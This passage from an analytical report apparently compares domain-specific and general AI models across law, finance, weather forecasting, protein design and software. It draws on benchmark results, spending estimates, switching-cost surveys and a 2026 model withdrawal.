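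Harvey responded by changing the base model again. In November 2026 it made experimental versions of four US open-weight models, and the best one met every criterion on 30.3% of Legal Agent Bench tasks. That would put it three points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, or about four tasks out of 120, which is within the margin of error. The two scores also come from separate runs, because Vals AI's list doesn't include Harvey's versions. A specialised model seems to be level with the best general one on this test again, and perhaps slightly ahead.

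Harvey doesn't use these experimental versions on customers' data. A month after announcing Tenet, it was using GPT-6 Astra to analyse documents and write drafts, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey praised the model's formatting and awareness of context, yet on Vals AI's list GPT-6 Astra completes only 7.08% of tasks, well below untrained Kimi K3. OpenAI's page is a customer story, not a neutral source, but Harvey's choice suggests that even the company that wrote the test doesn't pick models by their score on it. A law firm that buys Harvey is still paying to use a frontier model.

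### Independent tests of legal products

Vals AI has also tested finished legal products. In early 2025 it used blind assessments to compare several of them with lawyers from Cognia Law, an outside supplier of legal services, on seven kinds of task. Harvey entered its assistant for six of the seven and led the other tools, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The study was useful evidence that the products could do legal work, but it didn't include a general chatbot, so it couldn't show whether buyers needed a legal product.

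Vals AI's second legal report, in October 2025, compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, about the same as that of the legal products. On authoritativeness, meaning how well an answer rested on proper legal sources, ChatGPT scored 70% and the legal products averaged 76%. Legal research companies maintain databases of cases, while ChatGPT had to rely on the web. The legal products' lead on authoritativeness is therefore more likely to come from their databases than from better models, and a general model connected to the same databases might match them.

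These products and the ChatGPT of that time are now more than a year old. Vals AI's current ranking on Legal Agent Bench doesn't show how today's products compare, because it gives every model the same software and tools. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, publishes a separate ranking based on 120 private tasks from Harvey, but its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) also describes a test of language models, not of complete products. A firm choosing between Harvey and a general assistant therefore has no recent independent comparison of the two.

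### Finance

The best-known financial model lost its lead even faster than Harvey's did. In March 2023, researchers at the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on text that was slightly more than half financial. It outperformed general open models of similar size on financial tasks and was competitive on general ones.

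OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a series of questions about the figures in company reports, where later answers depend on earlier ones, GPT-4 got about 76% right, against 43% for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial documents.

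GPT-4 was newer than BloombergGPT, and its developer had probably spent far more on it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of financial training. A fair test would compare BloombergGPT with a general model of the same size and age, and BloombergGPT had done better in that comparison. But for most of these tasks, GPT-4 was still the better system for a bank to choose in 2023.

There is much less evidence from 2026 for finance than for law. XpertBench, a benchmark that covers both fields, includes scores only for general models. It is hard to say whether post-training now helps in finance as much as it helped Harvey without testing a current financial model against its own base model and the leading general models. BloombergGPT is a poor guide because Bloomberg trained it from scratch, whereas companies can now start with a much stronger open-weight model.

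### How long a lead lasts

In both law and finance, specialised training raised a model's score by a fixed amount, and general models kept improving until they scored higher than the specialised model. If the training adds *g* points and the best general models gain *r* points a month, the specialised model's lead should last about *g*/*r* months.

Harvey's first lead fits this quite well. In August 2024, Harvey was 13 points ahead of GPT-4o on BigLaw Bench. General models then gained about 30 points in 17 months, or 1.8 a month, so the lead should have lasted about seven months. Harvey announced after eight and a half months that newer models had passed it. On Legal Agent Bench, the best general score rose from under 10% in May 2026 to 27% in November, roughly three points a month. At that rate, general models would take about three months to gain the nine points that Tenet gained from training.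 These are rough calculations from a few scores, and Vals AI's changes to the test may account for some of the later rise.

A company can renew its lead by repeating the training on a newer base model, as Harvey did in November. This works only as long as someone keeps releasing better base models. According to Kimi's account of Tenet, Harvey found that Kimi K3 was already at the frontier in legal work before any post-training. Harvey has therefore depended on advances in general models for its own progress, even when it was competing with them.

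Some results don't fit the pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 is among the strongest general models, yet it completed only 5% of tasks on Vals AI's list. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) ranked an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, first in October, with 88.56% on LegalBench, a collection of shorter legal reasoning problems. A stronger general model doesn't always produce better legal documents. The low score could come from behavior such as stopping too early, or from a poor match with the test's software, and Harvey's kind of training might correct either one cheaply.

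Very large collections of documents are another possible exception. Before a merger, lawyers may have to search a company's entire files for risks, and Harvey's version of this task involves up to 80 million tokens. The best of Harvey's comparison systems met 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 new software that let it divide the files among helper models, which brought its score to 46.1%. Post-training contributed far more than the software, raising the score to 60.1%, mainly by teaching the model to delegate more of the reading. But delegation is a general skill that developers of general models also have good reason to teach, so this lead may not last either.

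General models seem less likely to catch up where the work depends on a firm's private knowledge. Harvey and a partner, Engram, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on about 100 million tokens of synthetic past client matters, so that it could find relevant earlier work without searching everything again. It performed competitively with leading general models and used 58% fewer tokens in the tasks it completed. This resembles NYU Langone's success with hospital records, since no developer of a general model has seen a firm's files. A real firm's archive is likely to be messier than the synthetic one, though. The firm also may not need a domain model to benefit, because a general model could search the same archive, although it would have to read more for each question.

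## Where do specialised systems beat general models in science, forecasting and software?

Domain models have their clearest lead in weather forecasting, which starts from measurements of the atmosphere rather than text that any general model can read. General models are starting to catch up in protein design, and specialised software models have competed mostly on speed. General agents can also run domain models as tools, so a laboratory that wants a domain model may end up using a general agent too.

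### Weather

A language model predicts which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. A weather model such as Google DeepMind's WeatherNext similarly predicts numbers that describe the atmosphere a short time ahead, then repeats the process from its own output until the forecast reaches 15 days. The main difference between the two is their training data. Google trained WeatherNext on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

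Conventional "dynamical" models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern air movement and heat. WeatherNext skips the equations and produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Google can therefore run 1,000 slightly different forecasts for each storm, up from 50 last year. The extra runs help most with rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 1% chance, 50 forecasts will miss it about 60% of the time, while 1,000 should include it about ten times.

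The US National Hurricane Center issues the official forecasts of a storm's track (where it will go) and intensity (how strong its winds will be). Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). For scale, the center's average five-day track error in the Atlantic was 162 nautical miles in 2025, and 30% of that is about 49 nautical miles, or 90 km. DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and an older method that blends several models and corrects their biases was more accurate than both.

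The 2026 figures cover only part of a season and come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. The center's own figures for 2025 show a smaller lead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, where the center had one of its most accurate seasons, the model did especially well from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

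Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, is the best-known recent case. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias made landfall in the Panhandle, near Destin. One storm is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the season's averages.

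The center's forecasters can see DeepMind's output, but their track forecasts are still less accurate, partly because they deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency. An evacuation is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait to see whether a shift in the models lasts before they move the official track. DeepMind had the smallest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, but its forecasts jumped around between runs. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

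According to the National Weather Service, the center began using AI models as guidance during the 2025 season after testing them with its partners. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the blends its forecasters rely on. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that forecasters still have to judge which models best fit a given storm, using live data from aircraft and satellites. He adds that physics-based models produced the baseline used to train the AI models.

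A domain model can still forecast poorly. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but was worse at intensity than a simple guess from past averages, Local 10 reports. Its developers have since introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

WeatherNext is more specialised than a chatbot but less specialised than the hurricane models it outperformed. Forecasters used to get a hurricane's track from coarse global models and its intensity from detailed regional models built for hurricanes. WeatherNext predicts both, along with ordinary weather, from data about 100 times coarser than the traditional models need, and Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why this works. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone research, told AFP that the company has no hurricane-specific model.

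All of these comparisons are between WeatherNext and other weather models or human forecasters, and none includes a language model. A hospital might choose OpenEvidence instead of ChatGPT, but a weather service that adopts WeatherNext probably would never have used ChatGPT to forecast storms. WeatherNext replaces or supplements a physics model, so adopting it does not reduce the number of general agents in use. Google DeepMind, which also develops Gemini, has released the WeatherNext models for anyone to use.

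### Protein design

Biologists often want a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cell. Many drugs work by binding in this way. Designers usually combine three kinds of domain model. A structure generator produces a three-dimensional shape that would fit against the target. A sequence model then picks amino acids that should fold into this shape. Finally, a structure predictor predicts how the resulting protein and the target would fit together, and the designers keep the candidates with the highest confidence scores. A laboratory makes these proteins and tests whether they bind.

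In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could do the first of these jobs by reasoning and writing code. For one receptor, the model proposed how a designed protein might interact with it, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes that would allow that interaction. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

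Systems that use specialised models throughout have mostly done better. RFdiffusion, a structure generator published in 2023, had a hit rate of 19% in its original paper. *Latent-X* (2025) introduced a newer design model and reported a range of hit rates across its targets. In the largest recent test, Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Claude agents ran open-source protein models against 16 targets, 15 of which gave usable results. Anthropic chose its scoring method using an earlier public collection of designs, which the paper also describes.

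| Designs | Share that bound |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 shapes, with specialised models for sequences and screening | 10.9% (35 of 322) |
| Earlier public collection, 13 targets | 11.1% (391 of 3,532) |
| RFdiffusion, five targets | 19% |
| Claude agents running specialised models, 15 targets | 26.8% (354 of 1,320) |
| Latent-X small binders | 10–64%, depending on the target |

These averages are a poor guide to which method is best, because some targets are far harder than others. Anthropic found that 72 of 90 designs bound to a receptor called TREM2, while none of 90 bound to a bacterial protein it had included as a test. Choosing different targets could easily double or halve an average. Results also depend on how strictly designers screen candidates before testing and on what a laboratory counts as binding, as OpenAI pointed out when it acknowledged RFdiffusion's higher rate.

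It is fairer to compare results on the same target. The Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (oaoage, 2026) lists 18 OpenAI binders for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. Anthropic tested all of these targets except IL-17A, so there is no comparison for more than half of OpenAI's binders. Anthropic's agents got 49 binders from 90 designs for IL-7Rα and 54 from 90 for VEGF-A. OpenAI's three IL-7Rα binders would match Anthropic's rate for that target only if they came from five or six designs, but OpenAI tested an average of 64 per target. The two companies used different laboratories, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

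OpenAI's second experiment had much higher hit rates. GPT-6 models rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that touch their target, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. But the models started from antibodies that already worked, which is easier than inventing a binder, so the 70% can't go in the table above.

General models look stronger in computational tests. On MotifBench, where a model must build a protein around a required structural feature, an internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. RFdiffusion is also three years old, and specialised models have advanced since. The Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA built *RFD4-Proteina* to work with sugars, DNA and RNA as well as proteins. OpenAI's models are still worse than specialised models at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence.

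Even so, general models have improved quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI was still building a separate protein model, GPT-4b micro, described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. Fifteen months later, its general models could design binders that worked, though not very often. They also accept instructions in plain language, such as how many helices a protein should have.

### Software

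Software is the largest of the three markets, and the one where specialists have the fewest advantages of their own. Code is text, and a great deal of it is public. Programs can also check much of the work. During training, a model edits a software project, the project's tests run, and the model is rewarded if they pass. Companies such as Cursor and Cognition, which sell tools to programmers, use this kind of post-training to turn open-weight models into coding models. But developers of general models can use the same method, and they have a strong incentive to do so because much of their business comes from coding.

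Cursor and Cognition both released coding models in October 2025, and both emphasised speed. Cursor said its model, Composer, was about four times as fast as models of similar ability, but its chart showed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead on quality. Cognition said its model, SWE-1.5, came close to the best models on quality and could write up to 950 tokens a second, 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that speed, a programmer would wait about 11 seconds for a 10,000-token change, compared with more than two minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

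Some of that speed came from the hardware rather than from specialisation. Cognition ran SWE-1.5 on Cerebras chips, which are designed to run models very quickly, and a general model would also run faster on them. The figures are also over a year old and come from the companies themselves. They show what the specialists were selling, but don't establish whether a coding model is now better value than the best general one.

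The coding companies depend on other developers' models, much as Harvey does. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, and Harvey later built Tenet on a newer model in the same series. If coding follows the same pattern as law, a specialist can stay close to the best general models by switching to a newer base model every few months, but it is unlikely to stay far ahead of them.

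Automatic checking therefore makes a field easier to train for, but this helps anyone with enough computing power, not just specialists. Weather forecasts are also easy to check, since the outcome is known within days, but producing them takes a model built for atmospheric data. Protein design is an intermediate case. A sequence of amino acids can be written as a string of letters, which suits a language model, and a structure predictor can quickly give a provisional score. The real test still needs a laboratory, so feedback is slower and more expensive than it is from running a program's tests.

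### Specialised models as tools

A general agent doesn't need to beat a domain model if it can run one. Anthropic's protein test shows how this works in practice. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview, worked through roughly these steps:

1. An operator gave the agent a list of targets, a 16,000-word guide to running a design project, and an account for renting computer chips. The budget was $10,000 and 24 hours for one target, or $50,000 and 48 hours for 14.
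2. The agent read about each target and chose which part of its surface to aim for.
3. It downloaded open-source protein models, installed them and checked that they worked.
4. It ran several structure generators, including RFdiffusion3, to propose shapes. It then used a sequence model, most often SolubleMPNN, to choose the amino acids.
5. It discarded duplicates and designs too similar to known proteins, and scored the rest with structure predictors. It usually put the best candidates through further rounds of improvement.
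6. It ranked 30 designs for each target, and two outside laboratories made and tested them.

Nobody stepped in to make a design decision. The designs that Claude ranked first bound 49% of the time, against 27% for all the designs. Shanehsazzadeh found that Claude's rankings did only about as well as the structure predictors' scores, on which it had largely based them. So the domain models seem to have supplied most of the ability to tell a good design from a bad one, while the agent chose, installed and coordinated them. About two thirds of the guide covered managing the work, and the rest covered the science.

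It is harder to tell how much the agent added compared with a human expert using the same tools. In an open competition on one target, RBX1, nine of 245 designs bound, against 28 of Claude's 90, or 23 by the organisers' way of counting. But the competition had different rules and budgets, its entrants included non-experts, and Claude had received reports on several earlier competitions, including this one. The author works for Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, but the company has released the prompts, designs and binding data for others to check.

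For a laboratory that works this way, the two kinds of AI are complements, so more demand for one tends to raise demand for the other. A better structure predictor makes each project more likely to succeed, which gives the laboratory more reason to pay for an agent to run the project. A better agent makes projects easier to run, so the laboratory runs more of them and uses the protein models more. A survey would correctly record the laboratory as a growing user of domain models, even though its use of general agents had also grown.

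Most of the money may go to the makers of general models. Every protein model in Anthropic's test was open-source and free for anyone to download, including people who wanted to design something harmful. The laboratory pays for rented chips and for Claude, so when it uses the protein models more, Anthropic earns more but the makers of those models earn nothing directly from the project.

This arrangement could still end if general models learn to do the specialised work. 凤凰网 notes that a company could then buy a GPT-6 subscription and stop paying for separate protein-design tools. In that case, a general model would replace domain models rather than the reverse.

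## Are buyers moving to domain models?

Buyers are spending more on domain models each year, but they are adding far more to their spending on general ones. In July 2026 Gartner estimated that buyers spent $1.6 billion on specialised models in 2025, out of $13.0 billion on all models, and forecast $4.9 billion out of $28.3 billion for 2026. That would raise the specialised share from 12% to 17%, but $11.9 billion (78%) of the $15.2 billion increase in total spending would go to general models.

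If spending on both kinds kept growing at 2026 rates, specialised models would need nearly four more years to catch up with general ones. It would probably take longer, because their growth advantage is shrinking. In 2024 spending on specialised models grew to 11 times its previous level, while spending on general models grew to four times. In 2026 the multiples are about three and two. Gartner's estimates also change considerably between editions. In July 2025 it had put the specialised share for that year at 8%, not 12%.

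In the same 2025 release, Gartner predicted that by 2027 more than half of the generative AI models that enterprises use will be specific to an industry or business function, up from 1% in 2024. This forecast is a share of models, while the spending figures are in dollars, so domain models could be most of the models in use and still a small share of spending. Suppose a bank runs six small models, each for one job such as sorting complaints, at $20,000 a year each, and four general models at $500,000 a year each. Domain models would make up 60% of its models and about 6% of its spending on models.

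Gartner's figures imply that spending per domain model will fall sharply relative to general models. In 2024 domain models were 1% of the total by number but 5% by spending, so buyers spent more than five times as much on each one as on a general model. If the forecast comes true and spending grows in 2027 as it did in 2026, they will spend about a third as much on each domain model as on a general one. That is possible, since companies can now fine-tune open-weight models cheaply, but it would mean that most of the new domain models are small.

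A count of models is a poor measure of risk. The bank's 60% figure would be the same even if its general models did nearly all of its autonomous work. Spending is a better measure of the effect on development, because developers receive that money. The best measure of the effect on use would be how much work buyers give to general agents, but no source reports this for hospitals, law firms, banks or laboratories.

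### Do the totals add up?

Gartner's total for general models looks much too low compared with one company's revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. The reported growth rate implies about $4.8 billion in the first quarter. That makes roughly $33 billion in nine months, compared with Gartner's $23.4 billion for all general models worldwide over the full year.

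Subscriptions that individuals buy from Anthropic can't explain the gap. According to the research firm Sacra, customers who each brought in at least $100,000 accounted for $26.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, more than Gartner's total.

The two sources probably count different things. Gartner measures what end users spend on models, and lists platforms for building applications separately. When a software company buys access to Claude and sells a product built on it, Anthropic records revenue, but the end user has paid for software. Gartner may also treat a coding agent such as Claude Code as an application instead of a model. This could make a large difference, because Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, estimates that AI developers' own coding agents now bring in $24 billion. These explanations are guesses, and Gartner may just have expected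 slower growth.

Gartner's figure for specialised models is probably incomplete too. OpenEvidence is free to US hospitals, so a count of spending misses most of its use. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines pays for chips and staff but may pay nothing for the model. But even three times Gartner's figure, $14.7 billion, would be less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. The specialised share of all spending is therefore more likely to be below 17% than above it.

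Two other sources also show spending concentrating on general models. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Its billing data covers about 70,000 companies, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reports that the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of this spending in October 2026, up from 67.7%. Menlo Ventures reports that frontier labs' share of spending on AI in use rose from 50% to 69% in a year.

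These figures are close only by coincidence. Ramp separates the most capable models from cheaper ones, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Menlo separates frontier developers from every other company that earns money when businesses use AI. A firm that moved from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet would lower Ramp's figure, but its money would still go to a frontier developer.

Neither source is neutral or fully representative. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its report appears under a banner congratulating the company on going public. Ramp's customers lean towards technology firms, and a small group of heavy users does most of the spending. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. A shift to domain models among hospitals or law firms could therefore easily be missing from Ramp's data.

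Menlo estimates that businesses spend $77.3 billion on AI applications, of which 76% goes to coding and chatbots and about 5%, or $3.7 billion, to healthcare. The healthcare figure measures spending on domain products rather than domain models. Some of that money goes to companies like Abridge and Ambience, which build on OpenAI's models.

A shift to domain models could be hardest to see in spending data when buyers use open-weight models. Menlo estimates that open-weight models account for 19% of use, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. On those figures, businesses pay less than a fifth as much for the same amount of use as they do with closed models. Harvey's Tenet and Google's MedGemma both started from open-weight models, so some of this use may come from domain models. Much of the rest is general use at a lower price.

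### Cheaper models or specialised ones?

Most of the buyers known to be moving away from the top models are choosing cheaper general ones. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, switched to DeepSeek V4, a general model from China. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, treats Lindy as an exception to the broader pattern of switching costs protecting established developers. The switch took revenue from a frontier developer, but Lindy's assistants still run on a general model and can be just as autonomous as before.

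Larger companies often make a similar move without changing supplier. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some businesses now set a standard model, such as GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet, as the default for all staff. The most capable models' share of tokens peaked at 53% in August 2026 and then fell to 45%. The average price of a million tokens also fell, from $1.15 in March to $0.68, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices.

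Few of these businesses are moving to open-weight models. Ramp's best proxy is the share of AI-buying firms that pay for platforms offering hundreds of models, including open-weight ones, which was 6.4%. These firms rarely leave the large developers. In June, 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the typical firm. Ramp suggests that cheap models let them do more with AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that low prices expanded use.

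Cheap general models weaken one of the main selling points of domain models, lower cost. In Taboga's comparison, running the same set of tests cost $5,631 with Claude Fable 5 and $712, about an eighth as much, with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. These totals are a better comparison than advertised prices because some models use far more tokens to reach an answer. Kimi K3 costs about half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its test run was only 29% cheaper. A buyer who mainly wants to save money can therefore get much of the saving from a general model, without preparing any training data.

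Some companies choose specialised models, and the investment firm Bridgewater is one of the strongest examples. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor describe its project in a *Financial Times* column published in Arabic, *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* (2026). Bridgewater first had its experts write detailed instructions for a model, but accuracy stalled below 80%. It then worked with the AI company Thinking Machines to fine-tune an open-weight Qwen model on how its own investors approach each problem. The fine-tuned model reached 85% accuracy, made about 30% fewer errors than frontier models, and cost a fourteenth as much.

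The columnists note that earlier specialised models often matched only the previous generation of frontier models. They think Bridgewater's lead may last longer because it rests on private knowledge, the same advantage NYU Langone had with its hospital records. Bridgewater's result is newer and more relevant to finance than BloombergGPT's, but the tests cover only one firm's own tasks, so they can't show how a bank's model would perform elsewhere.

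Other companies combine the two kinds of model. According to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), the freelance marketplace Upwork uses smaller tuned models for repeated, well-defined tasks, such as matching freelancers to clients, and reserves larger models for open-ended work. A firm that divides its work this way may use more domain models every year without giving up a general agent.

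PayPal has moved away from domain models. Before releasing an agent that helps people shop, it fine-tuned a small model for the agent. Accuracy improved in internal testing, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work with every new model.

### What switching costs

Changing the model inside a working product can take one line of code, but getting the product to work well again usually takes much longer. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the software around it. Of that group, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month, and 13% said it took almost no effort.

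In 45% of the swaps, either performance fell and the company had to rework its software, or the company went back to the old model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, explained that engineers build their software around how one model behaves, and a new model may behave differently. The survey did not cover why companies had switched or whether the new model was cheaper. It also has no separate figures for domain models. Switching to one might require more new software than switching to another general model.

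Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how often developers switch suppliers when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retires a model. Every application that depends on a retired model has to change or stop working. Kim searched public software projects for changes that moved away from retired models and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements. Where developers named the new model, only 8% switched to another company. Another 16% added a second supplier while keeping the first, and most took the replacement their existing supplier recommended.

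The work needed to switch to a new base model depended heavily on what the developers had built. Applications that only sent instructions to a model needed a median of six new lines of code, agents needed 63, and applications that used retrieval needed 155. Applications with a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the tuning did not carry over. The exact figure for fine-tuned applications is uncertain because there were only 62 of them and the gap was smaller in a hand-checked sample.

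A company with paying customers has to check whether the new model still gives good answers, and that probably takes up most of the several weeks of engineering. The six-line code changes came from public projects, many of which are small. Their developers often change the model's name without checking the results, and only 4.5% of the changes mentioned a set of tests.

Because of these costs, a small gain in accuracy may not be enough reason for a company to replace a general agent it already has. A company that has built a domain model faces even more work if it wants to change the base model. Harvey's leads in law lasted only months, so a firm that needs more than a month to put a new model into service would still be making the change for much of that lead.

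Switching can remain difficult even when prices fall. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research, argues that agents build up stored memory and other data that are expensive to move to another supplier. It also argues that open-weight models influence the market mainly as a credible alternative. A buyer can threaten to leave, get a better price, and then stay. If many buyers do this, the existence of domain models could lower the price of general agents without reducing their use.

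### The June 2026 withdrawal

Surveys can't show what buyers would do if a leading general model disappeared, but one did disappear for almost three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a US export-control order led it to disable Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

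The withdrawal resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's options for reasons unrelated to their preferences. If many buyers had switched to medical or legal models, that would suggest that domain models can replace frontier ones. If they had switched to other general models, the withdrawal would be an example of displacement.

The most detailed public data come from OpenRouter. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) divides OpenRouter's traffic by the company that made each model. These are the shares for six of its eight groups.

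| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change in points, 9–15 June to 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |

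Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points after the withdrawal, and the companies that gained share all make general models. According to the blog post, Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, took most of the share Anthropic lost. That conclusion is consistent with displacement, but it rests on weak evidence.

The main difficulty is that Z.ai launched a new model at almost the same time. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to some subscribers on 13 June, the day after the withdrawal. Daily OpenRouter figures suggest that the launch mattered more than the withdrawal. From 13 to 15 June, when Fable 5 was already unavailable, traffic to GLM models stayed below its usual level of about 63 billion tokens a day, although two of those days fell on a weekend. It rose to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced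 GLM-5.2 more widely, and to 600 billion the next day.

Fable 5 was also probably too small a part of Anthropic's business to explain the change. In the month after it returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. If the same proportion applied on OpenRouter, Fable 5 would account for about one percentage point of all traffic, while GLM gained 6.7 points. This comparison is rough because the two samples differ. Customers also had only three days with Fable 5 before it disappeared, so few could have built much around it.

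Anthropic's weekly traffic on OpenRouter fell only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion. That was still well above the roughly 4.6 trillion of the week before Fable 5 came out. The company lost market share mainly because the market was growing.

Ramp's data don't show Anthropic losing customers either. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share barely changed. This measure counts a firm as a customer however little it spends, so it could miss firms that moved only part of their spending elsewhere. Still, the simplest explanation is that most Fable 5 users went back to Anthropic's other models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in older OpenRouter data, where Anthropic's Sonnet models seemed to replace one another but not other companies' models. No published figures show which models Fable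 5's users chose in June 2026.

Other events also make the comparison harder. OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so buyers could not freely choose one obvious alternative. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that some companies had begun to complain about the cost of Claude before the withdrawal. They might have moved some work to cheaper models anyway.

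The episode provides almost no evidence about demand for domain models. OpenRouter mainly serves software developers choosing between general models, so a hospital that signed up for OpenEvidence or a law firm that gave more work to Harvey would not appear in its figures as a buyer of a domain model. There seem to be no published usage data for hospitals, law firms, banks or laboratories during those weeks. A longer withdrawal of a model that such organisations already depended on would be a much better test, especially if their domain suppliers published weekly usage from before and after the withdrawal.

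## How narrow is a domain model once it is built?

A domain model made from a general base usually keeps most of the base's abilities, and training in one field can improve its work in others. Safeguards are less durable, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have found methods for removing abilities, but the most durable methods are applied during a model's original training. Most companies that sell domain models start from a base that another company has already trained.

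### Choosing a base

Companies that build domain models want the strongest open-weight base they can get, and developers now build the strongest ones to act as agents. Muse Spark Open, which completed a quarter of Legal Agent Bench tasks without any training by Harvey, is an obvious candidate for a base. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as built for coding and agentic work, with 816 billion parameters and room for a million tokens of input. A day later Reflection AI, another US developer, released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company is promoting Beam for its efficiency in agent tasks.

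*Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* explains that Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, built its Thomson-1.0-Large model on Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen's developer had already trained that base model to follow instructions, so it was a general assistant before Thomson Reuters added any of its own data.

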